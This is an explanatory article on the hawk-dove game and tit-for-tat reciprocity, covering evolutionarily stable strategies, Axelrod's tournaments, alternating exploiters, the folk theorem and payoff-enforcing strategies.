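# Hawk-dove and tit-for-tat among agents that share a resource: when restraint lasts and when it collapses

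## What do the hawk-dove game and tit-for-tat describe?

In the hawk-dove game, two agents want the same resource, and each chooses whether to fight for it or hold back without seeing the other's choice. Biologists built the model in the 1970s to explain why animals of one species rarely fight to the death. Economists and political scientists call the same game chicken. Tit-for-tat is a rule for agents that meet repeatedly. An agent following it holds back at the first meeting and after that does whatever the other agent did last time. The rule became famous around 1980, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments for programs playing a related game, the prisoner's dilemma, and tit-for-tat won both.

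Combining the two lets us ask whether agents that meet repeatedly over a resource can keep sharing it just by copying each other's last move, when neither can take all of it without risking a fight.

### Two agents, one resource

In the hawk-dove game, V is the value of the resource and C is the harm from losing a fight. Each agent plays either hawk or dove. A hawk escalates to take the whole resource. A dove shares with another dove and yields to a hawk. These are behaviours, so the same animal may play hawk today and dove tomorrow.

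If two doves meet, they split the resource and each gets V/2. If a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets V and the dove leaves unhurt with 0. If two hawks meet, they fight. If they are equally strong, each has an even chance of winning V or losing C, for an average of (V − C)/2.

In this example, V = 2 and C = 4, so the harm from losing a fight is twice the value of the resource. The table shows the payoff to the agent whose move is listed on the left.

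| | Other agent plays hawk | Other agent plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | P = (V − C)/2 = −1 | T = V = 2 |
| Dove | S = 0 | R = V/2 = 1 |

In standard game theory notation, T is the temptation to exploit, R is the reward for mutual restraint, S is the sucker's payoff and P is the punishment for mutual aggression.

The payoff of V/2 for two doves assumes that they can divide the resource, or decide who gets it this time, with little loss. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, the British biologist John Maynard Smith (1974) analysed contests in which neither side can injure the other and whoever waits longer wins. No fixed waiting time is stable, because a rival can always wait a little longer. A particular distribution of random waiting times is stable, but the average payoff is then zero, because the two contestants together lose as much by waiting as the prize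 is worth. Doves that compete this way do no better than doves that always yield, so the payoff of 1 applies only to doves that can settle quickly.

### How it differs from the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. The payoffs, from best to worst, are T for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, and S for cooperating with a defector. In the hawk-dove game, dove corresponds to cooperating and hawk to defecting, but the two lowest payoffs are swapped, so the order is T > R > S > P. A player facing a hawk therefore does better by playing dove, whereas a player facing a defector in the prisoner's dilemma does better by defecting.

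In hawk-dove, the best reply is always the opposite of the other agent's move, whereas in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. Against a dove, hawk earns 2 and dove earns 1. Against a hawk, hawk earns −1 and dove earns 0, so an agent certain of facing a hawk does best to yield, because a fight is worse than being exploited.

The size of C determines which of the two games the agents are in. When C is less than V, the average payoff from a fight is positive, hawk is the better move against both hawks and doves, and the contest is a prisoner's dilemma. With V = 2 and C = 1, a fight is worth 0.5 on average, while yielding is worth 0. Two animals at the same patch of food could be in either game, depending on how badly they can injure each other.

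Chicken and snowdrift are games with the same payoff order as hawk-dove. In chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Swerving is dove, driving on is hawk, and two hawks crash. *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) illustrates snowdrift with two drivers stuck on either side of a drift. Clearing it brings each driver a benefit b and takes an amount of work c, which they split equally if both shovel. A driver who stays in the car while the other shovels gets b, two shovellers get b − c/2 each, a lone shoveller gets b − c, and if both stay put they get nothing. With b = 3 and c = 2, the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. These are the payoffs in the example above with one point added to each, which doesn't change anyone's best choice.

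The payoffs have the same order in all three stories, but the gaps between them can differ. The sizes of those gaps matter for predicting how many agents will fight.

### How many hawks a population settles on

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent can gain by changing its own alone. Hawk-dove has two obvious equilibria, in which one agent plays hawk and the other plays dove. Both require the agents to know which of them should yield, for example from a convention or an established pecking order.

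Take it away. Suppose that agents meet at random in a large population, that nothing marks one out from another, and that a proportion p of them play hawk. An agent that plays hawk then expects

p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V

and an agent that plays dove expects

(1 − p)V/2.

Hawk's expected payoff minus dove's is (V − pC)/2. When the share of hawks, p, is below V/C, this difference is positive, so hawk is the better move and hawks multiply. Above V/C, hawks meet other hawks so often that doves earn more and gain on them. The population settles at p = V/C, where the two moves earn the same. With V = 2 and C = 4, half the agents are hawks.

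At that point the average payoff is 0.5, compared with 1 if everyone played dove. The difference is lost to injuries, since hawks also average 0.5 and someone always gets the resource. Hawks meet each other in a quarter of all encounters, and the loser of each fight loses 4 points, so the average encounter destroys 1 point, or 0.5 per agent. Doebeli and Hauert therefore class the game as a social dilemma, even though doves never die out in it. In an all-dove population, no agent has a reason to stay a dove, because a lone hawk there earns 2.

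When fights cause more severe injuries, the population wastes less on fighting. If C rises to 20, only one agent in ten plays hawk, one encounter in a hundred turns into a fight, and the average payoff rises to 0.9. The average payoff is lowest when C equals V, because the whole population then plays hawk and loses as much from fighting as it wins. The University of Florida's *The Hawk-Dove Game*, an online lesson with simulation code, links the low frequency of fights, V²/C², to the restrained combat that biologists see in nature. Animals don't have to care about the good of their species to show this restraint, as long as they avoid serious injuries.

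The Nash condition alone doesn't show whether the mix will last. At an even mix of hawk and dove, an agent earns 0.5 whether it always plays hawk, always plays dove, or tosses a coin. No agent gains or loses by switching, so a population might drift away from the mix.

Biologists use a stricter notion, the evolutionarily stable strategy: a strategy that, once common in a population, no rare alternative can outperform. It comes from Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The logic of Animal Conflict*. Write E(I, J) for the payoff to strategy I when it meets strategy J. Then I is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative J, one of two things holds:

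- E(I, I) > E(J, I), so that a rare J does worse than the incumbents against the opponents it mostly meets; or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J), so that J ties while it is rare but falls behind once it meets copies of itself.

Neither pure strategy passes the test. Among doves, a hawk earns 2 while the doves earn 1, and among hawks, a dove earns 0 while the hawks earn −1. Playing hawk half the time does pass, by the second condition. If mutants play hawk with some other probability q, the incumbent strategy earns more against them than they earn against each other, by a margin of 2(q − ½)², which is always positive. For example, mutants that always fight do badly against each other, while mutants that always yield let the incumbents win more from them than they win from each other.

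Maynard Smith pointed out that a stable mix of this sort can take two forms. Half the agents may always play hawk and the other half always play dove, or every agent may choose at random each time. The payoffs are the same in both cases.

### Retaliation inside a single fight

So far an agent's move has not depended on what the other does, but this line of research began with an idea about retaliation, where it does. In 1970 George Price, whom Sigmund (2005), in *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory*, calls a maverick scientist from the US, sent the journal Nature a paper on how animals that retaliate could have a selective advantage. It was far too long, and Maynard Smith could not recommend it for publication. Maynard Smith then spent three months in Chicago, where he worked out the formal conditions for an evolutionarily stable strategy and tried them on Price's problem. In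 a 1997 interview, Web of Stories' *Developing the Evolutionary Stable Strategy theory*, he recalled that the terms hawk and dove were in common use because of the Vietnam War. He also recalled that when he looked for Price's paper to cite it, he found that Price had never published it and, he thought, had to go and bang on his door.

In their 1973 paper, Maynard Smith and Price started from puzzling behavior, such as snakes that wrestle without using their fangs. The usual explanation was that all-out fighting would harm the species. To test whether restraint could also benefit the individual, they simulated contests in which two animals alternated moves. At each move, an animal could use conventional tactics, use dangerous ones, or retreat. Winning added 60 points to an animal's score, a serious injury subtracted 100, and each dangerous move had a one-in-ten chance of causing such an injury.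 They ran 2,000 contests for every pairing of five strategies. The paper did not use the term "dove" or the symbols V and C.

Hawk used dangerous tactics until somebody was hurt or gave way. Mouse, the closest to a dove, never used them and fled from anyone who did. Hawk earned 80.0 against Mouse, but hawks averaged −19.5 against each other while Mouse got 19.5 against them, so a population of hawks could not last. The strategy that lasted was Retaliator, which fought conventionally until attacked and then hit back. Retaliators earned 29.0 against each other, while a Hawk among them averaged −18.1. An individual with no concern for its species did better by fighting with restraint, as long as the others would escalate if it did.

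The case for Retaliator's stability has a flaw that also applies to tit-for-tat. Mouse earned 29.0 among Retaliators, the same as Retaliator itself, because the two never fight. Maynard Smith and Price noted the tie and still counted Retaliator as stable. But their definition requires a second test after a tie, and Retaliator fails it because both strategies also earn 29.0 against Mouse. Selection therefore doesn't keep Mouse out. Prober-Retaliator, which occasionally attacks to see whether its opponent will retaliate, can then exploit Mouse. Maynard Smith and Price calculated that it would be the common type once Mouse made up more than 7% of the population.

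### Meeting again: tit-for-tat

Retaliator responds only to what happens in the current fight. In a repeated game, the same two agents play round after round, and each can react to what the other did in earlier rounds. The continuation probability, δ, is the chance that they play another round. A payoff in the next round therefore counts δ times as much as one now, a payoff in the round after that counts δ² times as much, and so on. If δ is 0.9, a relationship lasts ten rounds on average, and two agents that always share can expect 10 points each in the running example.

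When the game repeats, a strategy also differs from a move. *Evolution and Theory of Games*, a London Review of Books review of Maynard Smith's 1982 book, defines a strategy as a specification of what an animal will do in any situation it may find itself in. One strategy is to always play hawk. Another is tit-for-tat, which opens with dove and then copies the other agent's previous move. (Writers on repeated hawk-dove games also call it Retaliator, although the original Retaliator responded within a fight, not between rounds.) Two tit-for-tat agents share in every round. When a tit-for-tat agent meets a permanent hawk, it gets 0 in the first round and the hawk gets 2, then they fight in every later round and get −1 each.

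Axelrod's tournaments made tit-for-tat known outside biology. He invited people to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and matched every entry against every other, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The first tournament drew 14 entries and the second 63. Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat, one of the simplest programs, had the highest average score both times. Entrants in the second tournament did not know how long their matches would last. Axelrod drew the lengths from a distribution with a 0.00346 chance of ending at each move, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.997. He credited tit-for-tat's success to its never defecting first, retaliating when provoked, forgiving afterwards, not trying to outscore its partner, and being easy to understand.

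Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code of all 63 entries running again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat came first in about 63% of the replays. An entry by Otto Borufsen, which behaves much like tit-for-tat but has ways to break out of mutual defection, won about 31%, so with different luck his strategy might have become the famous one. They also found that the original field especially favoured tit-for-tat, and that several lesser-known entries performed strongly against a wider range of opponents and when moves sometimes went wrong.

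In 1981, Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton applied the result to evolution in an article in Science. According to the Ford School's magazine article *Robert Axelrod on the evolution of cooperation*, they asked whether a strategy does well among many others, whether it resists invasion once established, and whether it can get started at all. They concluded that tit-for-tat is evolutionarily stable. But Doebeli and Hauert cite a 1987 proof by Boyd and Lorberbaum that no deterministic strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Part of the problem is that an agent that always cooperates earns exactly as much among tit-for-tat agents as they do, just as Mouse does among Retaliators.

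These conclusions all concern the prisoner's dilemma. When Doebeli and Hauert wrote, researchers had only recently begun to study the repeated hawk-dove game. Its payoffs differ from those of the prisoner's dilemma in two ways, so the conclusions need checking before anyone applies them to a contested resource.

One difference between the games is whether retaliation lowers a player's payoff in that round. Under Axelrod's payoffs, a player facing a defector got 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, so retaliating was also the better move in that round. In hawk-dove, a player facing a hawk gets −1 for playing hawk and 0 for yielding. Retaliation therefore always lowers the agent's immediate payoff, and whether tit-for-tat can still sustain restraint in a population depends on how much the threat of retaliation spares the agent later.

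Hawk-dove also differs from the repeated prisoner's dilemma in how taking turns compares with sharing. Definitions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually include the condition 2R > T + S, which makes steady cooperation better than taking turns at exploiting each other. In Axelrod's tournaments, steady cooperation earned each player 3 points a round and alternation earned 2.5. In hawk-dove, 2R and T + S both equal V, so two agents that take turns playing hawk against the other's dove average 1 point a round each, the same as they would get by sharing.

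## When can reciprocity keep two agents sharing?

Sharing and taking turns give equal payoffs on average, and a partner can exploit this to take slightly more than its share from an agent playing tit-for-tat.

Tit-for-tat is collectively stable if, when everyone plays it, no single agent could earn more by switching to another strategy. *Modelling Reciprocal Altruism* (Stephens, 1996) takes this term from Axelrod. Collective stability is a weaker condition than evolutionary stability because it allows a rival strategy to tie. In hawk-dove with the standard payoffs, tit-for-tat narrowly fails to be collectively stable.

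### Three ways to play against tit-for-tat

An agent facing tit-for-tat only needs to track whether its partner will play dove or hawk next, which the agent's own last move determines. The chance of another round is also constant, so whenever the partner is about to play dove, the agent is in the same position as at the start, and whatever was best then is still best.

That leaves the agent with three candidate strategies: always play dove, always play hawk, or repeat a cycle of playing hawk and then yielding once so that its partner returns to dove. No other rule earns more than the best of these three. The thresholds below follow from this argument and the payoff definitions, and readers can check them by hand.

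Two tit-for-tat agents earn R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) over the whole relationship. A permanent hawk earns T once and P from then on, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Sharing is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = V/(V + C).

In the running example, the threshold is δ = 1/3. Compared with sharing, playing hawk gains 1 point in the first round and loses 2 in every later one, so the hawk comes out ahead only if the relationship is short. Sharing and permanent hawk are both worth 1.5 points at δ = 1/3, but at δ = 0.9 sharing is worth 10 and permanent hawk is worth −7.

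Geritz (2016), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, sets this matchup as an exercise and asks students to treat fights that do little harm separately from those that do a lot. The formula covers both cases, with the threshold rising to 2/3 when C is 1 and falling to 1/11 when C is 20. Permanent hawks are easier to deter when fights are dangerous, because an agent that never backs down faces that danger in every round after the first.

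Another of Geritz's exercises uses a strategy called Bully, which opens with hawk and then does the opposite of whatever its opponent did last. Against tit-for-tat it earns a repeating cycle of 2, −1, 0 and 1, which averages half a point a round. Bully beats steady sharing only when δ is below about 0.41.

### The alternating exploiter

The third candidate, an alternator, is harder to stop. It switches between hawk and dove every round, starting with hawk. Its tit-for-tat partner copies each move one round late, so the two always make opposite moves.

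| Round | Alternator plays | Partner plays | Alternator's total so far | Total so far from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hawk | dove | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | dove | hawk | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | hawk | dove | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | dove | hawk | 4 | 4 |

After each odd round, the alternator is 1 point ahead of an agent that shared all along, and after each even round the two are level. Since the relationship could end after any round, the alternator gains on average.

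Its expected total is (T + δS)/(1 − δ²). Setting that against R/(1 − δ) gives the second condition for tit-for-tat to be collectively stable:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

With the standard payoffs, T − R and R − S are both V/2, so the threshold is exactly 1, which no relationship that might end can meet.

This condition does not include C, the loss from a fight, because the alternator has already gone back to dove when its partner retaliates, so the two never fight. Raising C from 4 to 400 would not help. The partner can only take the resource in the next round, when the alternator loses exactly what it gained in the round before. If the game may end before that next round, the alternator gains more on average than it loses.

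Alternating gains little, though. The expected gain is 1/(1 + δ), the chance that the relationship ends after an odd number of rounds, multiplied by the 1 point at stake. At δ = 0.9, the alternator's expected total is 10.53 points, compared with 10 for a sharer.

In every hawk-dove game, the alternator is harder to deter than the permanent hawk. Because R < T and S > P, R − S is smaller than T − P, so the threshold for deterring the alternator is higher. Under Axelrod's tournament payoffs, which form a prisoner's dilemma, the thresholds are 1/2 for permanent defection and 2/3 for alternation. Matches in his second tournament were long enough that neither strategy could have gained by exploiting tit-for-tat.

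In simulated contests, some rules also score higher against tit-for-tat than it scores against itself. In *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk--Dove Game* (2019), tit-for-tat scored 99.3 against itself, while two other rules scored 101.6 and 110.2 against it. Permanent hawk scored only 30.6. The study's payoffs differ from those in the running example (two permanent hawks both ended with positive scores), so these margins don't measure the alternator's advantage here.

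### When half a resource is worth more than half its value

Sharing and alternating tie when half the resource is worth exactly half as much as the whole, but often it isn't. For example, a hungry animal gets more out of the first half of a meal than the second. If half the resource is worth 1.5 while the whole is still worth 2, two doves earn R = 1.5 each and the other payoffs stay the same.

The table gives the smallest δ at which tit-for-tat deters each exploiter, for different values of R. The other payoffs are T = 2, S = 0 and P = −1.

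| Value of half the resource (R) | Against a permanent hawk | Against an alternator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.40 | impossible |
| 1.0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

At R = 1.5, both conditions hold when δ is at least 1/3. A smaller R is enough in a long relationship. When δ is 0.9, tit-for-tat is collectively stable as long as R is at least 2/1.9, or about 1.05. Half of the resource then has to be worth only about 5% more than half the value of the whole, so modest diminishing returns are enough to remove the alternator's advantage.

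Tit-for-tat is harder to sustain when splitting the resource destroys some of its value. If two agents split something worth 2 and get only 0.8 each, both would earn more by taking turns with the whole thing, and no δ makes tit-for-tat stable. Even in an endless relationship, an agent that takes turns averages 1 point a round, while agents that share average 0.8. Its partner also averages 1, so "exploiter" no longer describes it well.

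Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, draws the same boundary for all games of this kind. He rescales the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0, and writes u for the payoff to a lone cooperator and 1 + v for the payoff to a lone defector. If u + v is below 1, two players earn most by cooperating every time; if it is above 1, they earn most by taking turns defecting. Rescaling the standard hawk-dove payoffs gives u = 1 − V/C and v = V/C. These add up to 1 whatever V and C are, so the standard game is on the boundary, and a small change in the value of half the resource moves it to one side or the other.

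### Tit-for-tat in other games

Stephens had already argued that biologists were leaving out games in which two animals do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily. He thought the usual requirement that steady cooperation do better was unnecessary, and that taking turns could be called cooperation with a delay if both animals end up better off.

His own example was guppies that swim up to a predator to inspect it. A fish that hangs back while its partner approaches learns something at little risk. If approaching is dangerous enough, the payoff for hanging back could exceed what the usual condition allows, but whether it does has to be measured. Vampire bats fit the standard model less well. A fed bat regurgitates blood for a starving one, but two bats gain nothing by feeding each other at the same moment, so their help has to alternate.

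Stephens listed five games that meet his conditions for reciprocal altruism. In three of them, simultaneous cooperation is no better than simultaneous defection and can be worse. He called these Cook's Dilemmas, after the proverb that too many cooks spoil the broth. He then set tit-for-tat against a strategy that alternates between cooperation and defection, with a random first move, and averaged the payoffs over many rounds.

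| Game | R, S, T, P | Where the two strategies settle |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prisoner's dilemma | 3, 0, 5, 1 | all tit-for-tat |
| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 3, 0, 7, 1 | 40% alternators |
| Strong Cook's Dilemma | 3, 0, 7, 3 | 67% alternators |
| Weak Cook's Dilemma | 0, 1, 5, 2 | 75% alternators |

In the fifth game, the unstable Cook's Dilemma, permanent defection does best and neither form of cooperation lasts. Tit-for-tat's reputation for stability is therefore based on only one row of this table. In the other three rows, alternators can invade but can't take over, because they do worse against each other than tit-for-tat does against them.

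Hawk-dove is not on the list because Stephens required that helping leave the helper worse off even when the other player defects (P > S). In hawk-dove, an agent that yields to a hawk avoids injury, so S > P. His method still works in that game. An alternator among tit-for-tat agents averages 1 point a round over an endless relationship, the same as they do, but falls behind once it meets another alternator.

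The chance that a relationship will end lets a few alternators into the population. If they always open with hawk and all other agents play tit-for-tat, the alternators' share settles at (1 − δ)/2, or one agent in twenty at δ = 0.9. Tit-for-tat fails the formal test, but this exploiter does little damage in long relationships.

### A punishment worth carrying out

Tit-for-tat deters too little because it punishes for only one round. Under a harsher rule, both agents share until one of them plays hawk alone. From then on, the wronged agent plays hawk and the offender yields in every round. If both play hawk in the same round, they ignore it and go back to sharing.

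An offender now gets T = 2 once and then nothing. Sharing is worth 1/(1 − δ), so it is at least as good as offending when δ is at least 1/2. In general, the threshold for δ is (T − R)/(T − S), which equals 1/2 for any V and C with the standard payoffs.

No rule can sustain steady sharing when δ is below 1/2. An agent that grabs the resource once can yield in every later round and get at least 0 each time, so grabbing is worth at least 2 whatever the other agent does. Below this threshold, steady sharing is worth less than 2. Tit-for-tat's threshold against permanent hawks is lower, at 1/3, only because a permanent hawk keeps fighting when it would do better by yielding.

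The threat also has to be credible, which means that the agents would really carry it out if it came to that. Here they would. One agent playing hawk while the other plays dove is an equilibrium of a single round. The offender gets 0 by yielding and would get −1 by fighting. The wronged agent gets 2 every time, more than it got from sharing, and has no reason to relent. In most games punishing somebody is a chore, but in hawk-dove the punisher gets the whole resource. (This also makes the rule brutal when an agent plays hawk by mistake, since a single slip costs it everything from then on.)

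Rasmusen (2009), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, describes the better-known grim strategy for the prisoner's dilemma. Both players cooperate until one defects, and then both defect forever. The threat is credible in that game because mutual defection is an equilibrium of a single round. In hawk-dove, the same strategy would commit both agents to fighting forever at −1 a round, when either could get 0 by giving way. An offender that expects the other agent to see this has little to fear. The harsher rule works because it settles in advance which agent yields.

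Suppose one of two tit-for-tat agents plays hawk once and then goes back to copying. If the wronged agent retaliates, the two alternate from then on, and it earns T, S, T, S and so on. If it ignores the offence, it earns R in every round. The alternator faced the same comparison, so whenever δ is high enough for tit-for-tat to deter an alternator, the wronged agent does better to ignore the offence. The only exception is when the two options are worth exactly the same, because then the alternator is deterred and the wronged agent has no reason to skip retaliating. With R = 1.5 and δ = 0.9, retaliating is worth 10.53 and ignoring the offence is worth 15. With the standard payoffs, retaliating is worth slightly more, but tit-for-tat doesn't deter the alternator there.

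Rasmusen says tit-for-tat is "almost never perfect" in the prisoner's dilemma, meaning that following it is sometimes irrational. In his version, cooperation gives each player 5, while a lone defector gets 10 and the victim gets −5. If the victim retaliates, each player alternates between 10 and −5, averaging 2.5, so the victim would rather overlook the first offence and return to getting 5.

In hawk-dove, tit-for-tat can also fail in a way that no value of δ can fix. If two tit-for-tat agents ever play hawk in the same round, each copies the other and they fight until the relationship ends. At δ = 0.9, the fight is worth −10 to each. An agent that yielded once and then returned to copying would get 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on, worth about 9.5. Neither agent benefits from continuing the fight, and they do so only because they are following the rule.

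### What the folk theorem allows

The harsher rule is one of many arrangements that two patient agents could keep up. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because they knew it before anyone had published it. If the agents care enough about the future, any pattern of play can last if it gives each agent more than it would get if the others punished it as harshly as they could. An agent that breaks the pattern loses its future share, which is worth more to it than whatever it could grab in a single round.

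The lowest payoff that others can force on an agent depends on the game. Nowak states the theorem with the payoff for mutual defection as this floor, which is right for the prisoner's dilemma. In hawk-dove the floor is 0, higher than the −1 from fighting, because the worst an opponent can do is play hawk every time, and the agent can respond by yielding.

Any achievable pair of averages above 0 is therefore possible. Two agents might earn 1 each by sharing. One might take the resource nine times out of ten and average 1.8 while the other averages 0.2. They might even waste most of the resource on fights and average 0.1 each, if each believes that any attempt to change the pattern will bring something worse. Rasmusen's version is blunter still. Any sequence of moves that somebody observes over a finite number of rounds is consistent with some equilibrium, provided that the players are patient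 and the game is unlikely to end soon. (Games with three or more players need a further condition, so that the others can punish an offender without punishing themselves.)

The theorem shows that sharing can last among patient agents. It gives no reason to expect sharing over the alternatives, so citing it as a prediction of cooperation is a mistake.

The theorem also assumes that there is no known last round. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who know which round is last will defect in it. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Rasmusen notes that this argument can fail when a single round has several equilibria, as it does in hawk-dove.

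Two agents in hawk-dove can share early on even when they know which round will be their last. In a three-round game with no discounting, for example, they can plan to share in the first round and then each take the whole resource once, so both finish with 3 points. If one of them takes the whole resource in the first round, the other takes it in both remaining rounds, and the agent that broke the plan finishes with 2. Neither agent gains by deviating at any point, because in each of the last two rounds one plays hawk and the other plays dove, whatever happened in the first.

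### What one agent can enforce alone

Every equilibrium depends on both agents responding sensibly to their incentives, but an agent might want to know what it can guarantee if its opponent does not. In *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, Dimou and McAvoy (2025) work out which relationships between the two players' expected payoffs one player can enforce, whatever the other does. They build on the work of Press and Dyson, who found strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that fix the ratio between the players' long-run payoffs.

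Their main result is that if any strategy, however complex, can enforce a relationship, so can a simple rule that uses only the opponent's last move and the probabilities with which the enforcer chose its own last move, so remembering more gives no extra control. They also give a formula for the lowest continuation probability at which each relationship can be enforced. Below that, the game usually ends before the enforcer can correct for its opponent's moves.

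They map the enforceable relationships in several examples, including the hawk-dove game with V = 2 and C = 4. Their conditions imply that an agent in this game can fix its opponent's average payoff at any level from 0 to 1 if δ is at least 1/2.

When δ = 0.9, the enforcer could hold the opponent to an average of exactly 1 by playing dove for certain until the opponent first plays hawk, then lowering its probability of playing dove to 8/9. An opponent that plays hawk in the first round and dove from then on earns 2 points in the first round and expects 8/9 of a point in each later round. The later rounds carry a total weight of 9, so its expected total is 2 + 8 = 10, the same as if it had shared throughout. If the opponent keeps playing hawk, the enforcer keeps adjusting its probability of playing dove, which drifts down towards 1/2, and the opponent's expected total is still 10.

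This control is of limited use, because an opponent that gets 10 points whatever it does has no reason either to be aggressive or to hold back. The enforcer can also lose points by using it. Against a permanent hawk it finishes with about −3.3 points, when it could have had 0 by yielding every time. It follows from the same conditions that the enforcer can't fix its own payoff at any level.

Reciprocity can also enforce an unequal split. When δ is at least 0.6, one agent, the enforcer, can ensure that its average payoff is always twice its opponent's. If the opponent always plays dove, it averages 2/3 of a point a round and the enforcer averages 4/3. If the opponent resists by always playing hawk, it averages −0.4 and the enforcer averages −0.8. Resistance hurts the enforcer twice as much, but the opponent still does better by giving in.

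Equal payoffs are harder to guarantee than unequal ones. Dimou and McAvoy prove that in symmetric games such as the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat enforces equality only when future payoffs count as much as present ones. In hawk-dove, no rule can guarantee equal payoffs when δ is below 1, because an agent has to make its first move before there is anything to copy. Against the alternator at δ = 0.9, the tit-for-tat agent expects 9.47 points and the alternator 10.53. But tit-for-tat copies every hawk move except possibly the last, so its partner can never finish more than 2 points ahead, however long the relationship lasts.

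## What do a generous first move and forgiveness change?

Tit-for-tat is generous only in its first move, when it plays dove. After that, it copies the other agent's previous move. An agent can also be generous by leaving a share of the resource when it moves first, or by not retaliating after it loses out to a hawk. In the running example, a first mover that leaves a share can lose everything, while an agent that opens with dove risks about half a point. How much an agent loses by forgiving a hawk depends on how much half of the resource is worth.

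### Moving first

Suppose two agents meet only once, and one moves first while the other watches and then responds. If the first mover plays hawk, the second can fight for a payoff of −1 or yield for 0, so it yields and the first mover takes the whole resource, worth 2. If the first mover plays dove, the second can share for 1 or take everything for 2, so it takes everything and the generous first mover gets nothing.

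Playing hawk first is an advantage only if the first mover cannot take the move back and the other agent knows this. A driver in a game of chicken meets both conditions by throwing the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other driver. Fights must also be dangerous. If C is less than V, the second agent does better to fight back, and the first mover gains nothing by going first.

Even a greedy first mover helps the pair, because nobody fights. If chance decides who goes first, each agent can expect 1 point, compared with 0.5 in a population where agents choose without seeing each other's moves and which settles at half hawks.

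When the same agent moves first in every round, it can keep taking 2 points a round for as long as the other agent yields. Repetition also makes steady sharing possible if the second agent has something to lose by yielding. Suppose the agents share, and whenever the first mover plays hawk, the second agent fights and they then go back to sharing. If the second agent ever yields to a hawk, or takes everything when the first mover has left it a share, the first mover plays hawk from then on and the second agent gets 0 in every later round.

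By fighting now, the second agent loses 1 point but protects a future share worth δ/(1 − δ), which is 9 points at δ = 0.9. By taking everything, it gains 1 point but forfeits the same 9. Both comparisons favour sharing when δ is at least 1/2. The first mover has no reason to play hawk either, since it would get −1 instead of 1. A first mover can therefore safely be generous in a long relationship, but it has a reason to be generous only if the other agent is prepared to fight for its share.

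If the agents swap the first move every round, neither needs to threaten the other. Each takes the whole resource when it goes first and yields when it goes second, so both average 1 point per round. At δ = 0.9, the agent that goes first in the opening round expects 10.53 points in total and the other 9.47, because the relationship may end before the second agent gets its turn.

### Opening with dove

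Both agents now choose blindly again in every round. Suspicious tit-for-tat opens with hawk and then, like tit-for-tat, copies the other agent's last move. The table gives the expected total at δ = 0.9 for the agent whose opening move is on the left, when both agents copy from the second round on.

| | Other agent opens with dove | Other agent opens with hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with dove | 10 | 9.47 |
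| Opens with hawk | 10.53 | −10 |

Two dove openers share in every round. A hawk opener and a dove opener swap moves each round, and two hawk openers fight until the relationship ends, so one dove opening is enough to prevent constant fighting. A player who opens with dove instead of hawk scores 0.53 points less against a dove opener and 19.47 points more against a hawk opener.

The four numbers have the same order as T, R, S and P, so choosing an opening is itself a hawk-dove game, with a much worse fight in it. In a large population of copying agents, the share that opens with hawk settles where both openings earn the same:

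(V/C) × (1 − δ)/(1 + δ).

At δ = 0 there is only one round, and the formula gives V/C, or 50%. At δ = 0.9 it gives 1/38, or about 2.6%. Two hawk openers then meet in one encounter out of 1,444, and the average agent expects 9.99 points over the relationship. If the agents chose hawk or dove by coin toss every round, they would expect 5.

This calculation assumes that everybody copies. In *Global Convergence for Replicator Dynamics of Repeated Snowdrift Games*, Ramazi and Cao (2019) let tit-for-tat and suspicious tit-for-tat compete with permanent hawks and doves. Pairs play a fixed number of rounds, m, and each strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average. They proved that the population always settles into a fixed mix of strategies, whatever mix it starts from.

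One resting point contains only the two copying strategies, tit-for-tat and suspicious tit-for-tat. With the payoffs of the running example, the formula gives suspicious tit-for-tat a share of 1/(2m) when the number of rounds, m, is odd, and zero when m is even. For nine rounds, the share is 1 in 18. Over an even number of rounds, a hawk opener and a dove opener take the resource equally often, so opening with hawk gains nothing and still risks a long fight with another hawk opener.

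The population can also end up half permanent hawks and half permanent doves, as it would if the game were not repeated. Ramazi and Cao found that this mix is stable for every set of hawk-dove payoffs. Over nine rounds, the average agent earns 4.5 points in this mix, compared with 8.94 when only the two copying strategies survive. Opening with dove loses few points, but that benefits only agents that already live among enough copiers, because the starting share of each strategy decides which outcome the population reaches.

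An agent that opens with dove can use tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two hawk moves (defections) in a row. In *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, a review of work on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Brembs (1996) explains how this rule can displace tit-for-tat when there are a few suspicious agents, which defect on their first move. Tit-for-two-tats ignores that defection, which leads the suspicious agents to cooperate, whereas tit-for-tat retaliates and gets caught in reprisals.

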